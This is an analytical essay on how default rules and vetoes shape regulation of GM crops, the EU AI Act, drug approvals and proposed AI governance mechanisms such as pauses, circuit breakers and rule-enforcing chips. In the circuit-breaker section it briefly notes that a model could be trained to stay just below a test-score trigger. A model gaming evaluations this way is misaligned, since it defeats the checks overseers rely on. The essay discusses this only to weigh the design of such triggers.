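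A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators working inside the company could help settle such questions if they can see its training plans and are free to report what they find.

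Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a stronger version of the unilateral pause. One leading company would stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its competitors did not pause too. This would limit the company's potential losses while giving the others a reason to respond. Irving acknowledges that this would be difficult because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were pausing.

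OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits that no developer would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI. One limit would use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and falls as models improve. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but less than other methods, partly because companies could manipulate the measure. Common limits would prevent rivals from training while one company pauses, but without a law, every important developer would have to accept them. Each could therefore veto the limits, and if one refused, the others would probably keep training too.

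## The European Union: genetically modified crops and the AI Act

In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act without waiting for AI developers to agree on common limits. The Act binds everyone who sells AI systems in the EU, but most systems can still enter the market freely. By contrast, European law forbids anyone to plant or sell a genetically modified (GM) crop without authorisation. The same institutions wrote both sets of rules, so comparing them comes closer than comparing countries does to isolating the effect of allowing or forbidding a technology by default.

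### How the Union decides

The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, must then agree on the same text. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires 55 per cent of the countries (15 of 27) with at least 65 per cent of the population. Thirteen countries can therefore block a law, and so can four if they have more than 35 per cent of the population. Parliament does not vote on individual GM crops. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, the Commission drafts a decision, and national officials vote on it in a committee and, if necessary, an appeal committee. A qualified majority can approve or reject the draft. If neither side has one, the result is "no opinion" and the Commission may decide alone.

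Such deadlocks are rare for other products. In 2012 only 82 of 1,946 committee votes ended in "no opinion", according to the European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015). The voting rule was more demanding then than it is today. Tsebelis (2005) calculated in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs* that only 3.6 per cent of the possible coalitions among 25 members could pass a measure under it. If countries had voted at random, about 93 per cent of votes would have produced no majority either way, but only 4 per cent did. Governments evidently agree on most products, so the voting rule alone can't explain why they deadlock over GM crops.

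### The halt in approvals, 1998 to 2004

In 1998 ten of the fifteen member states voted to approve MON810, a maize that produces its own insecticide, and only one voted against. GMWatch's *EU GM approval cannot hide widespread opposition* (2005) reported that governments had not managed to agree on an approval since.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would try to suspend new approvals until the Union had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Countries then had weighted votes in the Council, and these five held 30 of the 87. The other ten held 57, five short of the 62 they needed for a qualified majority.

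This blocking minority could stop ministers from approving a crop, but the rules then required the Commission to adopt its own draft if ministers failed to decide within three months. Doing so would have meant overriding several governments soon after mad cow disease had damaged public trust in food regulators. The Commission let applications wait instead, and approved no new GM crop or food crop until 2004. The five countries were not veto players by Tsebelis's definition, because the law did not require their agreement. Approvals still stopped because the default was restrictive and the Commission was reluctant to act alone.

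The Union adopted labelling and tracing rules in 2003. In May 2004 the Commission approved imports of a GM sweet maize after ministers deadlocked on it, and it soon approved a second maize the same way. Green members of the European Parliament called the procedure undemocratic, but the Commission rejected the criticism, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission rejects Greens' criticism of 'undemocratic' GM authorisations* (2004).

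The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In September 2006 its panel found that the Union had operated a moratorium in practice from June 1999 until at least August 2003, and had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 applications at issue. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe. It also found that bans by six member states lacked a proper risk assessment, but several of these bans survived. In 2005 ministers had reached the qualified majority needed to reject the Commission's proposals to lift eight national bans.

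### Imports approved, planting held back

Between 2003 and 2015, member states never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising any GM crop. The Commission still approved dozens for import as food or animal feed, but hardly any for planting.

By 2013 the Union was importing more than 60 per cent of its plant protein, mostly as soya from countries where about 90 per cent of the soya crop was genetically modified. The European Parliament could object to an authorisation but not stop it. Greens/EFA's *Thirty six objections and counting* lists 36 objections that Parliament passed from December 2015 onwards, nearly one a month, without effect.

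The Commission counted only three authorisations for planting GM crops since 1990. A court struck down one, for a potato called Amflora, and by 2015 only MON810, a GM maize, still had permission. Farmers grew it on 148,660 hectares in 2013, 92 per cent of them in Spain. That was 1.5 per cent of the Union's maize area, while GM maize covered about 90 per cent of the maize area in the United States. The European area has since shrunk.

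A maize called 1507 shows how an application could stall. Its developer applied to grow it in Europe in 2001, and in 2013 a court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. When ministers considered it in February 2014, nineteen countries opposed it and five supported it, but the opponents fell short of the qualified majority needed to reject it. The Commission could then have approved the maize but did not. In July 2014, Jean-Claude Juncker, the incoming Commission president, said he did not want the Commission to be able to approve a crop without the support of a majority of member states.

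The Commission also lacked that support for imported GM feed, but approved it anyway. Economic interests probably explain part of the difference. Feed without GM soya cost about €40 a tonne more under long-term contracts, so a refusal would have hurt livestock farmers throughout Europe, whereas few farmers outside Spain grew GM maize.

The Commission says it has little choice once the food safety authority finds a crop safe, because it must decide within a reasonable time and believes non-scientific objections cannot justify a Union-wide ban. *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal*, a legal analysis of the 2015 review, disputes this. It argues that the law lets the Commission consider "other legitimate factors", such as the effects on farming, and that courts have objected to its delays but have not said that it can never refuse approval. If the analysis is right, the Commission chose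 to treat scientific approval as decisive for imports, though the law did not require it to.

In 2015 the Union tried to break the deadlock by letting each country ban the planting of an authorised crop for reasons other than safety. The change took five years to pass. It gave governments a new veto, but many kept voting at EU level against crops they could now ban at home. Greens/EFA's *GM maize for cultivation* reports that in March 2017 sixteen countries voted against maize 1507 and another new maize, and only six voted in favour, although seventeen countries had already banned all GM maize from their fields. The Commission also proposed an opt-out for imported food and feed, which Parliament rejected in October 2015 by 577 votes to 75.

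### New genomic techniques

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules also cover plants produced by newer methods such as gene editing, which can alter a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. The ruling extended the restrictive default to a new technology without a vote, and anyone who wanted to loosen it needed a new law.

The Commission proposed one in July 2023. Governments argued about patents, among other things, and did not agree on a common position until March 2025. They reached a deal with Parliament that December. ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) explains that the law treats "category 1" plants as equivalent to conventional varieties once a national authority has verified their status. Category 1 plants have limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced.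 Other plants stay under the GM rules, including any edited to tolerate herbicides.

The last stage favoured the law's supporters because, once the Council has formally adopted its position, Parliament can amend or reject it only with a majority of all its members (361 of 720), however many vote. Seed Today's *European Parliament clears path for new genomic techniques regulation* reports that opponents did not have enough votes. The Council of the EU's *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) records that Parliament's president declared the text approved on 17 June 2026. The law applies only two years after it enters into force, so developers of these plants still need GM authorisation in December 2026.

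### How the AI Act passed

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, education and border control, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Their developers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. For most of the listed uses, developers assess their own compliance. For most other systems, the Act requires at most disclosure that AI is being used, and for many it requires nothing.

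General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can investigate a model and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

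Parliament and the Council both had to accept the Act, yet it passed in a little over three years. The default of having no European law suited few in either body, because each country might then have written its own and split the single market. In the veto player model, the default lay outside the core, meaning the players could agree on a replacement. No single government could veto the Act, because the Council needed only a qualified majority.

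The final negotiations on the AI Act nearly failed because of a dispute over general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect. The three countries had about 47 per cent of the Union's population, more than they needed to block the law, but they also needed a fourth country to join them.

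Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament got binding rules for general-purpose models, but the heavier duties applied only to the largest. It had also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, but accepted exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Governments accepted a ban on most systems that read emotions in workplaces and schools. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council approved it unanimously in May. As with the American chemicals law of 2016, the two sides could agree on a whole package because they traded concessions on the issues that divided them.

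### A deadline for the high-risk rules

The Act's duties were to start in stages, with most of the high-risk rules applying from 2 August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following European technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies writing these standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the high-risk standards only in October 2026. Many governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

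The European Commission proposed a postponement in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on 19 November 2025. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the duties for the listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and those for AI in regulated products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, they would have started in December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

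In March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a version that removed the Commission's discretion and made the two latest dates fixed. Governments wanted the same dates, but Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that talks broke down at the end of April after twelve hours. The dispute was about products that already had their own safety laws, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. According to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, Parliament's negotiators wanted to move these products largely out of the AI Act, and the Council resisted.

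They reached a compromise on 7 May. It kept the other products within the Act's direct scope but removed machinery, for which the Commission is to write similar requirements under the machinery law. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Bracy, in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, notes that the Commission had wanted to drop a duty to register some systems, but the compromise restored it.

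Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Only 23 members had abstained in March, so some supporters of a delay apparently disliked what negotiators had added. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The table shows the new timetable.

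| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Openness about AI use and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
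| High-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, everything in the table applies except the high-risk rules. Developers of general-purpose models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the start date did

The Act fixed a start date, so the high-risk duties would have taken effect without further action. Delaying them required a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, all by 2 August. In April, Parliament and the Council agreed on the delay but nearly lost it because they disagreed about toys and machines. If the Act had instead required a further vote to start the duties, their supporters would have had to win that vote, and the same breakdown would have kept the duties out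 of force.

The deadline also gave bargaining power to anyone who would lose little by missing it. German industry wanted relief from the Act, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had promised to press for it. Negotiators who needed a deal by the summer had a reason to give way on machinery. The ban on sexual images is weaker evidence of this bargaining, because The Next Web (2026) reported that both institutions already supported the ban.

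But the start date gave the high-risk duties only modest protection. Their opponents gathered the votes for a delay in eight months, while the opt-out for GM crops took five years to pass. As with Colorado's AI law, nobody had yet benefited from the duties and few people had a stake in defending them. The prospect of a delay may also have made it harder to refuse one, because the more companies slowed their preparations, the more disruptive it would have been to keep the original date. Conventus Law warned after the April breakdown that companies that had slowed their preparations since November were now exposed.

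Postponement also lets more systems escape the rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a developer that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Developers of systems for the listed uses gained sixteen more months to qualify. This exemption resembles the one for old chemicals in the United States, but many systems will probably lose it because developers revise software more often than manufacturers revise a chemical.

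Neither side was satisfied. The European consumer organisation BEUC complained of "dangerous loopholes", while a technology trade group called the postponement the "bare minimum". The Commission had estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million, while the industry association Digital Europe put unnecessary compliance costs at up to €31 billion. The two figures cover different changes, but the gap suggests how much more industry wanted. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Union has only given itself more time. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another postponement in 2027, and will again need a majority to get it.

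### Comparing crops and AI

European institutions postponed difficult decisions about both technologies. Farmers could not plant GM maize while the Commission put off deciding on it, but companies could keep selling high-risk AI systems while the Union postponed the rules covering them. By 2025 about a fifth of European companies with ten or more employees were using AI, according to Eurostat, the Union's statistics office, and hardly any of them had needed a regulator's approval. The conditional position predicts these opposite effects of delay, and differences between national constitutions cannot explain them.

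The two procedures differed in that the Commission could approve a crop on its own after a deadlock but could not postpone the AI Act without Parliament and the Council. Imported GM feed faced the same restrictive default and the same divided governments as seed for planting, yet it entered Europe in enormous quantities. A restrictive default held back GM crops only where the body with the final say was willing to leave it in place.

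Public opinion on the two technologies differed even more. In a 2010 survey for the Commission, Europeans tended to see no benefit in GM food and to think it unsafe. Many supermarkets refused to stock it even when it was legal, so European farmers would probably have planted far less of it than American farmers even under a permissive default. Chatbots had millions of European users before the AI Act passed. If the Act had required a licence for each model, governments might well have approved the popular ones quickly.

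Industry also had more political influence over the AI rules than over those for GM crops. Siemens and other large manufacturers lobbied to loosen the Act, and the German chancellor supported them. GM crops had fewer powerful supporters in Europe, though the default against them may be partly responsible. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in much of Europe. A company that moves away has less reason to lobby for change and fewer employees who vote there.

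The history of GM crops also cannot show that delay makes people safer. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence and found no sign that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Europe's restrictive default kept out a technology whose main feared harm to consumers has not appeared. The same default might be much more valuable for a technology that proved as dangerous as its critics feared.

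## Changing the default instead of the number of vetoes

A legislature can change who benefits from deadlock without adding or removing vetoes. It can specify in a law what happens if nobody acts by a certain date or after a certain event. A blocked vote may then end a restriction instead of preserving it, or ban a product instead of leaving it on sale.

### Why people refuse a rule they like

Most laws stay in force until somebody repeals them, so a vote on this year's policy also sets next year's default. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, studied how this affects bargaining. In their model, two players repeatedly choose between two policies. The players' preferences change from one period to the next, and the existing policy stays unless both agree to switch.

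The default matters only when the players disagree, so each thinks ahead to those occasions. A player who expects to want the looser policy in a future dispute may refuse to give it up now, even if the stricter one would be better at the moment. The other player does the reverse. This makes disagreements more common, which makes the default matter even more. In one numerical example, the two prefer the same policy 64 per cent of the time, but if they care about the future almost as much as the present, they hardly ever agree to change anything. The published article of the same title (Dziuda and Loeper 2016) shows that such gridlock can occur even between players with very similar preferences.

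Supermajority rules make the problem worse. Under simple majority rule, the median legislator always decides and has no need to protect a default against anyone. A sixty-vote rule requires more members to agree, and it also makes those with decisive votes more reluctant to compromise.

### How an end date can save a precaution, and then kill it

A sunset clause, which repeals a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, removes the fear that a temporary rule will become permanent. Suppose a cautious legislator and an ally of the industry must both agree to any change, and no law yet restricts a new technology. After an accident, both want a precaution this year. It is worth 10 points a year to the cautious legislator and 2 points this year to the industry's ally. Next year, the ally is equally likely to gain 2 points from it or lose 6.

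| Choice this year | Cautious legislator's expected total | Industry ally's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 5 | 1 |
| Precaution with no end date | 20 | 0 |
| Precaution that expires after a year | 15 | 3 |

The industry's ally accepts the temporary precaution but rejects the permanent one, because the cautious legislator could block its repeal. But half the time, the temporary precaution lapses while the cautious legislator still wants it. If the technology is as dangerous as that legislator believes, the lapse could be disastrous.

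Supporters of a precaution should therefore offer an end date only when they need to. If the accident had been bad enough that the industry's ally valued the precaution at more than 3 points this year, the permanent version would have passed. Dziuda and Loeper sketch the same bargain and expect it to produce both temporary and permanent laws.

They also find that, under fairly mild conditions, the players do better in total if policy always returns to a fixed default. This holds for at least one of the two possible defaults but not necessarily both, so a sunset clause that restores the wrong one can do harm. Their measure of welfare counts only the players, not others the technology might injure.

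In 1994 the US Congress passed an assault weapons ban, which stopped the manufacture and sale to civilians of many semi-automatic guns and of new magazines holding more than ten rounds. Its sponsors accepted a ten-year limit to help get it passed, and the House still approved the ban by only 216 votes to 214. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired that September. If it had been permanent, its opponents would have needed sixty Senate votes to repeal it.

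A law with an end date can still become permanent. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave investigators sixteen surveillance powers that were due to expire after four years, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Sunset clauses may therefore not reassure legislators who remember this.

Permissions can expire too. The European Union approves the active ingredients of pesticides for limited periods, so deadlock over a renewal should take a product off the market. In 2023 national governments twice failed to reach a qualified majority for or against renewing approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. The Commission, which could then decide alone, renewed the approval for ten years.

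### Start dates with a penalty for delay

A fixed start date, like the AI Act's, makes a rule take effect unless someone stops it. Such a date is less useful when an agency still has to write the details. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) reports that American agencies miss statutory deadlines much more often than they meet them, and that a deadline speeds up a rule by only a few months on average.

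Congress has sometimes written what lawyers call a hammer into a law, a penalty that takes effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline. A 1984 law on hazardous waste banned certain methods of disposal unless the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules for them in time. Companies that would normally have gained from delay now needed the agency to finish the rules. The Toxic Substances Control Act sets deadlines for restricting chemicals but has no such penalty, and the agency has missed some of those deadlines by years.

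A hammer provision can also favour whoever likes the agency's proposed rules. Under a 1990 food labelling law, the proposed rules would become final if the agency did not complete a final version within 24 months.

Hammers seem to make agencies act faster. But one case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that officials neglected other duties, passed decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. If the penalty for missing a deadline is a ban, a badly written rule may at least be easier to correct than a harm that has already happened.

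### What a regulator's silence means

A review clock limits the time a regulator has to decide on a product. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new medicine 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. By the time the company withdrew it in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Congress ended automatic approval later that year so that keeping a dangerous drug off the market would no longer depend on a reviewer's persistence. Since then companies have had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, as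 they do for new tobacco products.

In 1992 Congress gave the FDA a different kind of deadline, under which a drug stayed off the market even if its review ran late. Drug companies would pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the agency could lose that money if it did not finish 90% of reviews on time. It had six months for priority drugs and twelve months for other drugs, which was reduced to ten in 1997.

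*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth, the peak in approvals moved with it.

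Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline also had more safety problems later. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, they had 3.3 times the odds of acquiring a new black-box warning, the most serious kind, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and its standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to 32.

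An earlier study led by Carpenter found a similar pattern. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, against 3 per cent of the other 216. That is only about 14 drugs against 6 or 7, so reclassifying a few could change the result. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the FDA's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals near the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant. Carpenter's team rechecked its data and stood by them. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later challenged the 2012 paper as well, in *Time Enough for Safety*.

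The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer to review, so the result probably isn't explained by doubtful drugs taking longer to review. Haste is a plausible explanation because the FDA tends to settle a drug's warning label at the end of a review, and its staff had told government inspectors that they rushed this work. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients got useful drugs sooner. Carpenter's team had argued in 2008 that hiring more reviewers would speed up approvals without the same risk, Psychiatric Times reported.

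If a deadline that threatens only an agency's budget can rush its decisions, automatic approval is probably more dangerous, because an understaffed regulator could approve a product just by failing to act. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would carry some of this risk, because they would lapse if the Secretary of Commerce did nothing.

### Restrictions that start by themselves

American stock exchanges adopted "circuit breakers" after the crash of 1987 to stop trading automatically when prices fall far enough. Today, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index at most times of the trading day stops all trading for fifteen minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends it for the day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020 without anyone having to vote on whether conditions were bad enough.

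China introduced a similar system in January 2016 and suspended it after four days. Its thresholds were lower, and investors seem to have rushed to sell before trading stopped, which made it stop sooner.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar approach for AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the think tank Chatham House. Governments would agree in advance on which risks are unacceptable and which conditions trigger emergency powers, and they would have the technical means to shut down a model.

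A share index is public and exact, whereas people can argue for months over whether an AI system caused an accident. If officials must first agree that the trigger condition has been met, their decision becomes a new veto point. A test score is easier to use as a trigger, but a developer could train a model to stay just below the threshold. A trigger based on deaths would come too late if the first accident were a catastrophe.

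### A veto over military uses of AI research

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want universities and other institutions to be able to stop the military use of AI research. They argue that ethics statements have little effect because the people who write them have no power to refuse a transfer or deployment. They would give that power to committees that include people from the communities most at risk, with appeals and protection against retaliation. Universities could write the committees' power into their licences, and funders could make it a condition of grants.

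They illustrate the problem with a simple model in which responsibility weakens as it passes along a chain of institutions. With six institutions and their default settings, only about 13 per cent of the responsibility remains enforceable. A veto raises this to 100 per cent, but only because the model assumes everyone obeys it.

Disagreement has different effects in their three precedents. An ethics board for medical research must approve a study before it begins, and an exporter of controlled technology needs a licence, so in both cases deadlock blocks the activity. The nuclear non-proliferation system is weaker. Inspectors can report a violation, but sanctions need a vote in the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

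The sample charter describes a university committee of eight members and requires five votes to veto a military use within 30 days. A tie would apparently let the use go ahead. If each member were equally likely to vote either way, the committee would stop 36 per cent of cases. If the charter instead required five votes to permit a use, it would stop 64 per cent.

The Security Council reversed a default in this way when it lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement. The sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal made a formal complaint, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single veto could bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. A resolution to continue the relief won only four of fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia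 and China refused to recognise them, which shows that even automatic sanctions depend on governments to enforce them.

Another weakness is that the proposed committees could veto transfers and deployments but, to protect free inquiry, not publication. An army could therefore use published work without asking them.

Sahoo and colleagues respond to the objection that vetoes would slow useful research by arguing that the veto is narrow in scope, and they estimate a delay of 30 to 60 days. They also argue that the world accepted slower development of nuclear energy to prevent the spread of weapons. That precedent may count against them, since burning coal in place of some reactors killed people.

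### Approval built into chips

In *Part III* of a series on AI chips that enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips that would accept new rules only if every state whose approval is required had signed them. The rules would expire after, say, three months, so that everyone had to install the latest version. No such system is in use, and governments would also have to keep track of powerful chips made without it.

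Because every state must sign, the one most tolerant of risk limits how strict the rules can become. What happens when the states cannot agree depends on how engineers have configured the chips:

| Arrangement for deadlock | What the chips do when the rules expire | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stop working | States that can best bear a shutdown |
| Some of the states can extend the current rules | Carry on as before | States content with the current rules |
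| Restrictive baseline | Run only small or previously approved computations | States that want frontier research to slow |

A default of complete shutdown would invite blackmail, because a state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and switch off everyone else's. Letting a majority extend the current rules would stop a single state from doing this, but with three approving states, any two could still threaten the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in its own data centres.

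The baseline would let people keep using approved AI models while research on more powerful ones stopped. Aarne and Petrie think this would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips. They also consider a system in which rules could only become looser. It might suit a world where most large computations had been banned after an accident and would be permitted one at a time, but no one could tighten the rules in response to a new danger.

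### When the main powers will not agree

All these arrangements require an initial agreement, and Wilkinson and colleagues think binding global rules are nearly impossible now. The United States can regulate its own AI companies, so it sees no reason to let other countries regulate them. China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights. Either country can therefore veto a treaty. Without a treaty, developers face only national laws, which are mostly permissive.

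Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful, and their calculation suggests that the disagreement is partly about how much states value winning an AI race. Suppose that keeping to an agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The state should then break the agreement only if moving first gives it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning (1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9)). If winning is worth 2, the figure falls to 56 per cent. Chatham House describes two governments that both see AI as the key to global dominance, which suggests that the higher value may be closer to the truth.

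Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to weaken these vetoes, as the Chernobyl disaster did in nuclear safety and the 2008 financial crash did in banking regulation. They want governments to draft treaties in advance and adopt them quickly when a crisis comes. Their examples can't show how often crises have this effect, and they acknowledge that the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. But preparation takes few resources, and a government with a draft ready has a good chance of setting the agenda.

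Rules adopted in a panic may also block systems that would have done a lot of good. Suppose a restrictive baseline stops a hundred new AI systems, one of which would have caused a disaster. Blocking them all is worthwhile only if the disaster would have been more than 99 times as bad as the average loss from blocking one of the other systems. An engineered pandemic could easily be that bad, while a costly software failure might not be. The loss also grows with time. A three-month wait for a system that helps design medicines does much less harm than a deadlock lasting years. An end date would limit that loss and might persuade a reluctant power to sign, but the same power could later let the restriction lapse by refusing to renew it.
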